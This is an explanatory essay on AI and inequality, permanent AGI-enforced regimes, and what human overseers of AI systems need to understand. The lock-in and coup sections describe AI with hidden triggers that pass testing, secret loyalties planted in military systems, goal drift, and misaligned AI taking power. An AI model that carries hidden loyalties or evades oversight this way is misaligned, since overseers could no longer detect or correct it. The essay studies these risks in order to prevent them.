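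Current labour data show little of the predicted effect. Barr said in a July 2026 speech that he saw little evidence that AI was displacing workers across the economy, though it may have made it harder for young people to enter some kinds of job. Imas told Patel much the same a month earlier, citing analysis by Yale's Budget Lab. He said hiring of junior software developers was still increasing, but was lower than the earlier trend implied.

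AI may not affect the poor first. In a Federal Reserve household survey, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with no more than a high school education. Barr also describes an experiment in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses. AI cut their average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%, and it most helped those who had done worst without it. This suggests that AI could narrow some gaps among workers, but the experiment does not show how income would divide between workers and owners.

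High employment is also weaker evidence against Trammell and Patel than it seems, because their model allows for high employment and rising wages until shortly before full automation. While people remain a bottleneck, better machines make their work more valuable. On Kellogg Insight's podcast *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, the economist Ben Jones argues from the history of innovation that automation always creates new bottlenecks that only humans can solve, which would mean that full automation never arrives.

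An earlier warning might come from individual supply chains. Trammell notes that capital's share of the income from American computers and electronics has been very stable at only about half, counting the work that went into the parts and machines as well as the final assembly. If that share approached 100% for any important product, the bottlenecks would have started to disappear.

### Countries without much capital

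For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest ones. Poor countries have many workers who become far more productive once they get modern equipment. A country with a tenth of a rich country's income per person would catch up in about 119 years if it grew at 4% a year and the rich country at 2%.

If machines could replace workers, having many workers would stop being an advantage. Trammell and Patel expect countries' incomes per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with, so a ten-to-one gap would remain. Countries with oil or useful minerals might do better, but natural resources bring in only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

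Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could stop or reverse the convergence between poor and rich countries. When a technology's winners and losers live in the same country, the government can tax the winners to compensate the losers. No institution can do this across borders on the necessary scale, and governments mostly care about their own citizens. However, Korinek and Stiglitz call the uncertainty about AI's effects vast, and think some countries, such as China, have already changed enough to be among the winners.

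Leicht concludes that people outside the United States should worry more than people in San Francisco, because they can't vote for the government that taxes the leading developers. He thinks their countries could keep growing at today's pace and still become irrelevant next to those with the best AI. Some, he thinks, would worsen their position by blocking foreign AI to protect their own industries. He notes that attempts to cut a country off from the world economy have rarely lasted. A country could presumably abandon the policy, though Leicht expects that doing so would be more painful the longer it waits.

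Trammell advises poorer countries to buy shares in the global economy now, perhaps through a state fund. When returns are very high, modest savings can fund a lot of consumption. This would work less well if most of the gains went to a few private companies that such a fund couldn't invest in.

### Property and control

A fortune can compound for centuries only if its owners keep their legal claim to it. *Dos Capital* quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd to imagine AI having fantastic abilities while remaining under human control and subject to property law "as commonly understood in 2025". He expects ideas about property to change considerably if AI creates great abundance.

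The Chinese land reform and the abolition of slavery give him some support, since both cancelled legal claims to property. Even a 1% yearly risk that a government or revolution cancels the largest fortunes would probably end them before the ratio of the two families' wealth reached 6.7 to 1.

Trammell and Patel mention this condition, saying that the shocks could disappear if people use AI to make the world more stable, or if trusts let ancestors control their wealth for longer. But they assume this stability to trace its consequences, and their economic argument gives no reason to expect that property rights will last.

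Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks these models rest on an even larger assumption, that humans will still be in charge. If AI systems are much better than people at investing and can legally own property, he expects them to end up with nearly all of it. If the law forbids them to own property, they will have difficulty doing business. Even where humans remain the legal owners, they may be unable to judge their AI advisers' decisions. In any of these cases, it might hardly matter which human families had been the richest.

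Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from all the premises, stated and unstated, but doubts that such a world would last long. Trammell and Patel say they are only exploring what Piketty's model implies for an automated economy. That is a fair defence of the essay as economics, but it also means that nobody should read the essay as a forecast of who will own the world's wealth in 2200.

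### Whether a tax could undo the division

In this model, compounding produces inequality that a government with enough power could reverse at any time. A yearly tax of about 1.9% on the faster-growing fortune would have kept the two families equal. After a century without the tax, the government could still equalise them by transferring about 43% of the larger fortune to the smaller one.

Trammell and Patel recommend a progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. People seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they will spend themselves, so taxing inheritances should do less to discourage saving than taxing the living would.

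Albrecht objects that taxes on capital would hurt workers as long as wages matter. Suppose savers insist on earning at least 4% after tax. If the government takes half of their capital income, they will pay only for machines that earn at least 8% before tax. Firms then use fewer machines, each worker produces less, and wages fall. A worldwide tax wouldn't solve this, because savers could still spend their money instead of investing it.

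This is a serious objection to relying on the tax during a long transition. But it doesn't account for the revenue, which the government could pay to workers. And if wages had already shrunk to almost nothing, the tax could reduce them only slightly. The tax would slow growth, a drawback Trammell and Patel accept.

Preventing poverty would be much easier than preventing inequality. Mowshowitz notes that in such a rich economy, a very small tax could give everybody a comfortable life. Trammell and Patel later added that, in a simple model of a fully automated economy, a flat consumption tax with the revenue paid out equally to everyone would not discourage saving. But it would still let capital ownership become completely concentrated, and they worry about the political power that comes with ownership.

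Owners could also move their capital to avoid taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its taxes, so all new investment goes to the other. At returns of 5% a year, the lower-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade. At returns of 100%, this would take a year. Large countries can sometimes force small ones to cooperate. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks that hid American customers' accounts with a 30% tax on payments from America, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. In an automated world, however, the low-tax country might soon outgrow all the others combined, so they could no longer threaten it.

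The power to tax could disappear even if the tax itself remained simple. Trammell and Patel think that as long as democracy lasts, redistribution would be easier than it is now, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. They also think democracy could survive even if workers lost their economic importance. Mowshowitz agrees that voters would probably redistribute on a massive scale if they were still in control, but he doubts they would stay in control once they had no economic or military power.

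Economists can partly assess whether a tax on capital would succeed, mainly by studying how capital moves. But whether anyone with the power to levy the tax would try depends on who governs, and Imas told Patel that the mathematical models behind his and Trammell's writing contain no political economy.

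## The argument that AI could keep a regime unchanged indefinitely

The economic models leave out how a ruling group would hold on to power, which is the main subject of *AGI and Lock-in*. The essay argues that a group with AGI could build an institution that pursues the group's chosen aims, whatever they are, for at least millions of years. The argument has four premises:

1. An institution can store a detailed description of its goals indefinitely without losing any of it.
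2. Engineers can build AGI systems that pursue those goals.
3. The institution can notice and correct any system whose goals start to change.
4. If the institution already dominates the world militarily and economically, it can stop anyone else from disrupting it.

In the country of the twelve families, the council could hand the army, the courts and the tax office to AI systems designed to preserve the ranks. The council members' grandchildren might later want reform and be unable to achieve it.

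The premises are about what would be feasible for somebody willing to pay for it. They do not require superintelligence.

### Storing a goal without loss

Written rules leave out most of what the people who wrote them thought. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have said about organ transplants. An institution with AGI could store an entire artificial mind instead of a text. This mind might spend years discussing difficult cases with the founders, and later generations could start it up and ask it questions.

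Such a mind would be a digital file, and computers can protect a file by keeping several copies and going with the majority. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The majority of three copies is wrong only if at least two of them are, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%. With five copies it is 0.001%, and with eleven it is less than one in two billion. If the institution compared eleven copies every year and replaced the faulty ones, and the same 1% applied each year, the digit would have about a 0.04% chance of being lost in a million years. With only three copies, the chance would be 26% in the first thousand years.

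Longer files need little extra protection. In this example, each additional pair of copies makes an error at least 25 times less likely, so four more copies keep a file 600 times as long equally safe. Error-correcting codes can achieve the same reliability with much less storage. If the copies are in different parts of the world, a single earthquake can't destroy them all.

*AGI and Lock-in* describes this part of the argument as solid, and that seems right. The mathematics goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1950s.

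### Errors that all copies share

The calculation assumes that the copies go wrong independently. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance each year of an error that affects every copy at once.

| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority, independent errors only | Chance with the shared error added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 11 | 0.00000004% | 0.1% |

A million copies of an AI would do no better than eleven, because they would all vote for the same wrong answer. If each such institution had a 0.1% chance per year of losing its original goals, half would lose them within 693 years.

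Value drift, a gradual and unintended change in goals, could easily be an error of this kind. If ten thousand identical systems read the same argument against hereditary rank, it might persuade all of them. Because no hardware would have failed, error correction would preserve their new views as reliably as the old ones.

How serious goal drift is depends on how AGI systems store their goals. If engineers could put the goals in a separate file that learning never changes, they would only need to protect that file. But people's values seem to be spread across their habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and new experiences sometimes change them. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that AGI might be similar, and most of its advice about drift addresses that case.

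One recommendation is to give the voting systems different backgrounds so that they are less likely to make the same mistake. This should help with errors that come from a system's particular experiences, but it wouldn't remove a flaw they all acquired in their original training.

### Asking the original

A stronger safeguard is to keep an untouched copy of the first system and consult it. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution meant.

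Suppose that after 5,000 years one of the twelve families adopts a digital child, and nobody knows whether it can inherit a council seat. The institution starts several copies of the original system and gives each one the evidence in a different order, and the copies then discuss the case and decide. For everyday work, the institution uses systems that it regularly resets to a tested state. A system doing long research can't be reset as often, so less experienced copies have to approve each of its new designs.

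These comparisons can reveal drift in several ways. A later system might plainly contradict what the founders said. The original, given an accurate summary of the later system's reasoning, might conclude with certainty that the later system had broken a rule. Or the copies might reach different verdicts just because they received the arguments in a different order.

The original knows nothing about the last 5,000 years, and learning enough to judge the case properly may make it drift in the same way as the systems it is checking. If it learns very little, it may object only because it is out of date, just as a doctor from 1400 would probably be horrified by an accurate one-page summary of modern surgery.

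An institution that feared drift more than anything else could avoid it by keeping its systems away from troublesome arguments, banning philosophy or even stopping all technological progress. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that even incoherent values could last if nobody was allowed to examine them. But an institution that stopped learning too early might not manage to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

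The original could also have been disloyal from the start. Testers can put a system through thousands of simulated crises, but it might misbehave only when it sees something that they can't produce. For example, a system could behave perfectly until somebody showed it the two large prime factors of a particular 600-digit number. The system could easily check them by multiplying, but finding them can be practically impossible for testers. The essay proposes close supervision whenever a system meets an unprecedented input, along with tools for reading its internal computations. According to the essay, it is more likely than not that an institution willing to pay heavily could eventually build AGI that was transparent enough.

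### How sure the essay is about loyal machines

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less confident about building loyal systems and preventing drift than about storing information. They suspect that people could give AGI the intended goals with enough time and effort. A dominant institution would find this easier, because it could use slow and expensive methods without worrying about competitors. It could also accept a system whose values were only close to its own, if the alternative was to trust a long series of human successors.

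They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift, but admit that they cannot identify and rule out every source. If building loyal systems and preventing drift were each 70% likely to be feasible, and the two were independent, the chance of both would be 49%. The two are probably not independent, since good tools for reading a system's computations would help with both.

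According to *AGI and Lock-in*, if nobody learns to control AGI, AI systems with unintended goals are more likely to end up ruling the world than history is to continue as before. The human hierarchy would then be gone, but people might be no freer to change what replaced it.

### Keeping everyone else from interfering

Toby Ord has estimated the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, human civilisation would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a million years, even if nothing else threatened it. To last several million years, an institution would therefore have to withstand natural disasters better than humans can. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that it could, because the greatest danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes is dust that blocks the sun for years and kills crops, which machines with nuclear power wouldn't need.

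Machines could watch human opponents. The essay estimates that computer chips with about the processing power of a human brain cost $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, constantly watching one person would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people around $700 trillion, or seven times the world's annual output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the total would be 7% of that output. This would take 8 to 26 years if computing prices kept falling at historical rates.

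According to the essay, such extreme surveillance would probably be unnecessary. An institution that already controlled the world might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. The essay is more tentative about computer security, because a very centralised system might be vulnerable to a single attack.

Alien civilisations are the main exception, but models suggest that humanity won't meet any for billions of years. The essay expresses especially high confidence that an institution could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it wouldn't need to make any progress. It rates stability for a trillion years as more likely than not if aliens don't interfere, and puts the chance that it is feasible at 20% or more.

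All of this applies to an institution that is already dominant. The essay assumes that most of the world's military and economic powers have agreed to create it, or that it has somehow gained uncontested control.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

In early 1917, soldiers in Petrograd fired on demonstrators one day and mutinied the next. The tsar abdicated within the week. Like the French Guards in 1789, the soldiers had stopped obeying a ruler who depended on them. Smaller refusals also matter, such as a police officer warning a friend about a raid or a clerk losing a file.

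*AGI and Lock-in* distinguishes this kind of collapse from a rebellion that could win even if every soldier stayed loyal. Replacing soldiers and civil servants with reliably loyal machines would prevent this kind of collapse, but whether such a rebellion succeeded would depend on how much stronger the government was than its population.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe how a small group might use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. People at an AI company could build secret loyalties into military systems, which would pass the army's tests and act on those loyalties later. A few insiders could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for planning, hacking and developing weapons. *AI-enabled coups* recommends that governments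 buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a single hidden loyalty couldn't control all of them.

A ruler who replaced his soldiers with AI would have to trust the AI. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that doing so would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the ruler could no longer easily use people to control it. An attempt to make a human hierarchy permanent could therefore end it. This gives a cautious ruler a reason to keep some human soldiers, but ambitious people have often taken bigger risks.

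### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Some evidence about automated control already exists. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) investigated whether local governments in China bought facial-recognition AI in response to unrest, and whether it reduced unrest. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases by police and other security agencies from facial-recognition AI companies.

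The study compared each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with itself over time, after removing changes that affected the whole country. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents, the security agencies' AI purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 contracts. The average was 1.7 contracts per quarter.

AI purchases were only slightly higher than usual before the unrest, so there is little sign that places were already buying more because they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues also looked at unrest they could predict from the local weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, and found a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The weather shouldn't affect police purchasing directly, so this result makes it more likely that the unrest caused the purchases.

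They tested whether the technology worked in a similar way. Weather that usually increases unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures whose security agencies had already bought more facial-recognition AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. Agencies that bought more AI also later hired fewer police, and a larger share of those hires worked at desks, which is a small step towards needing fewer people who might refuse an order.

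The purchases also helped the industry. Two years after their first contract from a prefecture with high recent unrest, companies had produced about 49% more software than they otherwise would have, some of it for commercial customers. Unrest could therefore lead to better surveillance technology, which the government could buy to suppress later unrest.

Beraja and colleagues state that they do not claim China's stability rests mainly on AI. The study covers only a few years, and a government can face fewer protests without becoming less likely to fall in the next century. People still made the arrests, so the findings show that AI can strengthen a regime that has human police, but not what would happen if it had none.

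### Other ways for values to last

In the Forethought essay, MacAskill gives several more reasons why values might stop changing. One is that rulers might stop dying. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate his personality closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Rulers who did die could design their successors. MacAskill argues that most future minds will probably be artificial, so their makers will choose what those minds want. Dictators who designed their subjects to approve of them might not need surveillance. In the country of the twelve families, farmers designed this way would not revolt to end the ranks, because they would like the ranks too.

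This could happen without a dictator. Ordinary parents might choose to have children who share the moral views of their time, and society would lose whatever progress comes from young people disagreeing with their elders. Adults might also alter themselves. A religious believer could choose to become unable to doubt, or a party member could make their loyalty permanent to prove it was sincere.

Lasting peace between rivals could have a similar effect. If defence became much easier than attack and stayed that way, even weak powers could keep their territory forever, and conquest would no longer replace one regime with another. MacAskill thinks this might happen if people settled other star systems. Whoever was richest or most powerful when settlement began could end up with most of the territory permanently.

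MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, and both are equally likely today. If the variance fell by a third by 2100, an informed observer could then give one outcome a probability of about 79% and the other about 21%.

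The same figure could describe a one-in-three chance that the matter is completely settled this century and a two-in-three chance that none of it is. So the estimate is not a measure of how likely a permanent regime is. It also includes good outcomes, human extinction and AI takeover, although MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to other causes. He reaches the figure by judgement, without a calculation others could check.

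### Hanson's objections

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of *What We Owe the Future*, Robin Hanson argues that MacAskill's book confuses two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power with fixed values might take over the world, or many competing groups might gradually converge on whatever values help them win. Only the first would preserve a particular regime. The second might produce a galaxy full of beings who did little except work and compete, regardless of who was in charge at the beginning.

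*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that loyal AGI could weaken this kind of selection. If AGI systems can pursue any goal equally well, a group that wants to build cathedrals can fight as effectively as one that wants power for its own sake. But the first group would still use resources to build cathedrals, so over a long enough period, a group that put everything into growth would probably become larger.

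Hanson also argues that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any of their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software can be copied forever, but it too changes and "consistently rots". He sees many good reasons to doubt that an AGI's values would form a separate module that stays the same while the rest of the system develops.

The proposal to consult a stored original answers part of this. A city can't bring back its founders to ask whether it still follows their wishes. Old software mostly stops working because the machines and programs around it have changed, so an exact copy running on an exact simulation of its original computer would behave as it always did. But this defence only shows that an institution could preserve its goals. It might still become worse at achieving them as its rules accumulated and its methods became outdated.

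An institution like that would eventually lose to a better competitor, but if it had none, it might stay in power despite its incompetence. Hanson's point about decay is therefore strongest in a world with several powers.

### Rival powers

Foreign pressure helped end the Tokugawa order and Soviet rule, and technology seems less likely to remove it than any other source of change. A government could cure ageing, automate its army and monitor every citizen, and still face pressure from a neighbour with the same advantages.

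MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the rest. He reasons that if AI capabilities grow at an accelerating rate, a small lead can quickly become decisive. For example, a country's capabilities might double in twelve months, then in six, then in three, and so on, while its rival follows the same path six months later. The leader would be about 1.4 times as capable as the rival after a year, and nearly five times as capable after 22.5 months. If each doubling took twelve months, the ratio would stay at 1.4.

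Hanson doubts that one power could pull ahead so quickly, though he thinks this is the only one of MacAskill's scenarios that comes close to explaining a takeover. The example also assumes that the rival can't copy or steal the leader's technology. If the rival can, the lead might never become decisive.

Rivals could also agree to stop competing. Two governments could build their armies so that every machine enforced a treaty between them, provided that each could inspect the other's systems well enough to confirm this. Such a treaty might prevent wars, which would be very good, but it could also protect each country's hierarchy from the other.

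*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, recommends acting early to prevent an extreme concentration of power. Its proposals include spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. These measures would make it harder for anyone to become dominant, which is probably easier than removing a dominant power later.

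### Whether anyone would do it

A permanent regime might never exist even if it is feasible. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals they could never change, even if they changed their minds. It also suggests that most people might eventually reach similar conclusions about what is good, in which case it would matter less who was in power at the start.

A group could increase its security gradually without deciding to make anything permanent, as in MacAskill's idea of "lock-in escape velocity". Great wealth would make the extra security cheap. Rulers might also need more stability just to remain secure for their own lifetimes. If AGI made political events happen ten times as fast, the median length of a modern autocracy would fall from 14 years to about 17 months. Rulers frightened by this might pay for surveillance and automated armies that could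 also serve them for much longer.

MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that some people would try to keep control, because attempts to hold on to power and impose an ideology are so common in history. Those attempts are good evidence for this, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone would succeed, since nearly all of them failed. The argument that AGI would change this depends on the premises about loyalty and drift.

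### Using the same methods to protect rights

An institution could use these methods to protect a right or a procedure instead of a ruler. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of a system designed to ensure that civilisation makes its decisions democratically. This kind of institution would resist every source of change except those it was designed to accept, such as a vote. It could prevent a violent revolution while leaving the population free to replace the government.

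In the country of the twelve families, an automated army built to follow an electoral law would not carry out an order from the council to cancel an election. Human soldiers might obey the council out of fear. The machines' reliability would then protect the farmers, as long as the law let the farmers vote.

Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to protect open debate and limit competition could itself fix everyone's values. MacAskill recognises this tension, which he calls the "lock-in paradox". He says a society may need to make some institutions permanent to prevent someone from making much more permanent. If voters could amend anything, they could abolish elections, so the institutions' designers would have to prevent voters from changing some things.

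Elections might also fail to protect a society that could design its own citizens. If the council had been allowed to decide what the next generation of farmers would want, it could obey the law, hold every election on time and win them all.

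## What a person must understand to oversee a system

In the country of the twelve families, an army built to obey the electoral law protects the farmers only as long as it actually obeys that law. The council could have ordered a secret exception. Somebody would have to discover the exception and be able to respond, which raises the question of how much that person would need to know.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the aim of reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to achieve it. They arrive at four conditions:

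- **Causal power.** The person can change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives them no such power.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who badly needs sleep may be unable to, and so may someone whose job is so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
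- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risks. A racist who supervises university admissions software might overrule it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

Oversight is effective only if a person has the power, knowledge and self-control to correct a system, and wants to correct it. An engineer loyal to the council could have the first three and still choose not to correct the army. A farmer might badly want to correct it but lack the power and knowledge.

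According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If an agency gives a clerk no way to recognise a mistake, the clerk is not morally responsible for missing it, even if catching mistakes is part of the job. Sterz and colleagues do not intend this as a legal definition.

They also say that an overseer's knowledge only has to be enough for the purpose, not perfect. This is sensible, but it is hard to check in advance whether an overseer knows enough, because that depends on what goes wrong.

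### From a warning sign to a correction

Gaube and colleagues break oversight into steps. To monitor a system, people must have access to relevant information, detect it, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must be able to act, and a suitable action must be feasible at that moment.

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to recommend which claims to refuse, and a caseworker reviews each recommendation before the agency sends a letter. One woman's employer has reported her March wages twice, so her income appears to be over the limit and the model recommends refusal.

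The caseworker can catch this only if the screen shows the wage records. If it shows just "refuse" and a confidence score, the evidence is in a database that the caseworker never opens. The records also have to arrive in time, since a correction that comes after the woman has missed her rent helps her much less.

A caseworker can easily overlook two identical payments in a list of forty, even with the records on the screen. The agency could have the software highlight them. But if it highlights a dozen things in every claim, the caseworker will probably start ignoring the highlights.

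The caseworker must then interpret the apparent duplicate payment, which could also be a bonus or wages from a second job. In a hypothetical example, the model recommends 10,000 refusals, of which 200 are wrong. A payment that looks like a duplicate appears in 120 of the wrong refusals and 294 of the correct ones, so a refusal with such a payment is wrong in 120 of 414 cases, or 29% of the time. Always trusting the model in these cases would miss all 120 errors, and always overruling it would be a mistake 71% of the time, so the sensible response is to phone the employer.

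To do that, the caseworker needs the authority to delay a decision and the willingness to use it. Sterz and colleagues warn that an overseer who has to file a report after every override may let a bad output stand if they doubt they could justify overruling it. The caseworker also needs enough time to make the call. If the agency allows three minutes per claim, the caseworker may understand the problem and still approve the refusal.

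A weakness at any step can undo good work at the others. If each of the five steps independently succeeded 90% of the time, the agency would correct only 59% of the errors. Teaching the caseworker more about the model would mainly improve interpretation, and perhaps detection.

### Four kinds of understanding

Comprehension here means being able to explain, without help, what a system does, why it does it, and how it can fail, in as much detail as the decision at hand requires. This combines several kinds of knowledge, and a person can have one without the others.

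| Kind of knowledge | What someone might know about the benefits model |
|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | It estimates eligibility from wage records and does badly with people who have several employers |
| Predicting behaviour | It will probably recommend refusing this claim, and about 2% of its refusals will be wrong |
| Explaining one output | It recommended refusing this claim because the March wages appear twice |
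| Internal workings | How the numbers inside the model turn wage records into a recommendation |

After watching the model for a year, a caseworker may be good at predicting its recommendations without knowing the reasons for them. A claimant's lawyer who finds out exactly why one claim failed may still be unable to predict what the model will recommend for the next.

What a person needs to know to oversee a system depends on the decision they have to make. A minister deciding whether the agency should use the model needs to know its purpose, its limits and how often it is wrong. A caseworker has to explain individual outputs, because a claimant can't contest a refusal without knowing the reason for it. Neither needs to know how the model works internally to deal with duplicate wages.

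The limited evidence on what overseers ask for fits this. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which four groups of three people checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to use what they knew of the system's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had awarded unfairly. They also wanted to know more about its capabilities and how it reached its decisions. The workshops were small and were meant to find out what overseers want, which may differ from what helps them catch errors.

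Understanding a system's internal workings matters more when its past behaviour could be misleading. An extreme example is the system that behaves perfectly until it receives the factors of a particular 600-digit number. An inspector might know its purpose, predict its behaviour correctly a million times and explain every output, and still be wrong about its loyalty. Hidden loyalty is a serious worry in an automated army, but a remote one in a model that assesses wage records.

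### Why a nuclear licence is an imperfect model

A standard of understanding can be demanding and still leave out much about the system. In the United States, nuclear reactor operators need a federal licence, but they are not expected to be able to design a reactor. To get the licence, they must pass a written examination and an operating test on the plant's systems, its procedures and basic reactor physics. The examiners test a representative sample of this material, and operators must requalify regularly.

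Licensed operators can still make serious mistakes. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a control-panel light went out when the plant sent a relief valve the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators thought the valve was shut, and within minutes they cut back the emergency cooling water. Knowing that the light showed only the signal, not the valve's position, would probably have helped them more than knowing advanced nuclear physics.

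The comparison with nuclear licensing is weaker for trained neural networks. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that nuclear licensing certifies that people understand engineered systems whose principles are well established. Examiners can grade an explanation of why pressure rises in a reactor because engineers know the cause. Often nobody knows why a neural network produced a particular output, so examiners would have no correct explanation to grade against.

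Sampling is also less informative for AI models than for physical equipment. An operator who understands one pump understands every pump of the same design, but a model that handles one question correctly may fail when somebody rewords it. An examination for AI overseers could reasonably cover a system's purpose, its known failures and how to stop it, but not an equivalent of reactor physics, because researchers have not yet worked one out.

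### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers what overseers need to understand, as well as their powers to override and stop a system. Makers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to "properly understand" the system's relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances".

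Of the four kinds of knowledge, the article mostly requires knowledge of the system's purpose and limits, along with some ability to explain its outputs. It doesn't require anyone to understand the system's internal workings, a requirement nobody could meet. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a test for whether a particular overseer understands enough.

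Sterz and colleagues describe the requirements as a loose collection. Some are concrete, such as a stop button, but proper understanding could mean almost anything. The article singles out automation bias, although tiredness and many other biases also affect overseers. It doesn't mention understanding a system's inputs, which is where the mistake was in the benefits example. Standards bodies are supposed to fill in the details, and courts would have to decide what counts as effective in a dispute.

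An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and from August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to define how much understanding is enough. They worry that AI can improve people's work while weakening their grasp of it, an effect researchers have begun to test in experiments. Their "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" is the least understanding that someone in a given role needs to keep three abilities.

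The first is verification, which for the caseworker means testing a refusal against the evidence instead of accepting it because it sounds right. The second is reconstruction, or working out under time pressure how the agency should have decided a claim that the model got wrong. The third is boundary awareness, or recognising a claim that the model can't handle, perhaps because half the records are missing, and passing it to someone else. Lin and colleagues say that being good at one of these can't make up for lacking another.

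A person can meet the threshold without being able to do the whole job by hand. A programmer, for example, can forget a language's exact syntax but must be able to reason about how the program might fail. Lin and colleagues suggest checking this without AI assistance, for example by planting a bug in software for a programmer to diagnose, or errors in medical charts for a doctor to find. If the AI helped, the check would show only that the person can follow an explanation, not that they can find the problem themselves.

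One argument is that oversight tends to collapse suddenly rather than decline gradually. On ordinary days the AI makes up for whatever its users have forgotten, so nobody notices the loss. When something unusual happens, the users can't work out what went wrong.

*Position* gives no measurements of such a collapse, but a deadline could produce one. Suppose the caseworker has 15 minutes to rework a claim before the woman's payments stop. If the job slows from 10 minutes to 14, she is unaffected, but if it takes 16, her payments stop. Across many claims, a caseworker who was slowing down would miss deadlines on the hardest ones first, so an agency that tested its staff regularly would probably see a gradual decline. Regular testing is therefore more useful than a single pass mark, since there may be no obvious place to set the mark.

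If people can't reach the threshold, Lin and colleagues recommend redesigning how they work with the system, adding a second reviewer, limiting what the system may do alone, or moving the responsibility to somebody who can exercise it. They warn that redesign can fail. If the software makes caseworkers type a reason before each approval but the agency still rewards speed, the caseworkers will soon type the same few words every time.

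The proposal doesn't specify the threshold for any particular job, or who has the authority to stop work when people fall below it. Comprehension audits are meant to provide that authority.

### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits for companies that develop the most advanced AI, where a researcher can now be responsible for work that no person has read. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and there are signs that human reviewers of open-source AI projects comment less per line of code than they used to.

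Independent auditors would choose a contribution, meaning a piece of research or development that somebody is accountable for, such as a new dataset or a change to how the company trains a model. It might consist of hundreds of code changes. The auditors study it without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. For up to about ninety minutes, the team explains what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer questions.

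For every important aspect, at least one person on the team has to be able to answer. The depth required comes in three tiers:

| Tier | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and the process and decisions behind it |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited | The inside of the model and the root causes of its behaviour, where nobody has to know more than the field does |

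The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass is for gaps in less critical areas, including gaps left by an expert who has resigned, and sets a deadline for closing them. A single critical gap results in a failure. The company must then pause development of the contribution and the release of anything that depends on it, including for internal use, until the auditors confirm the team has fixed the gap. The pause normally continues during an appeal. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

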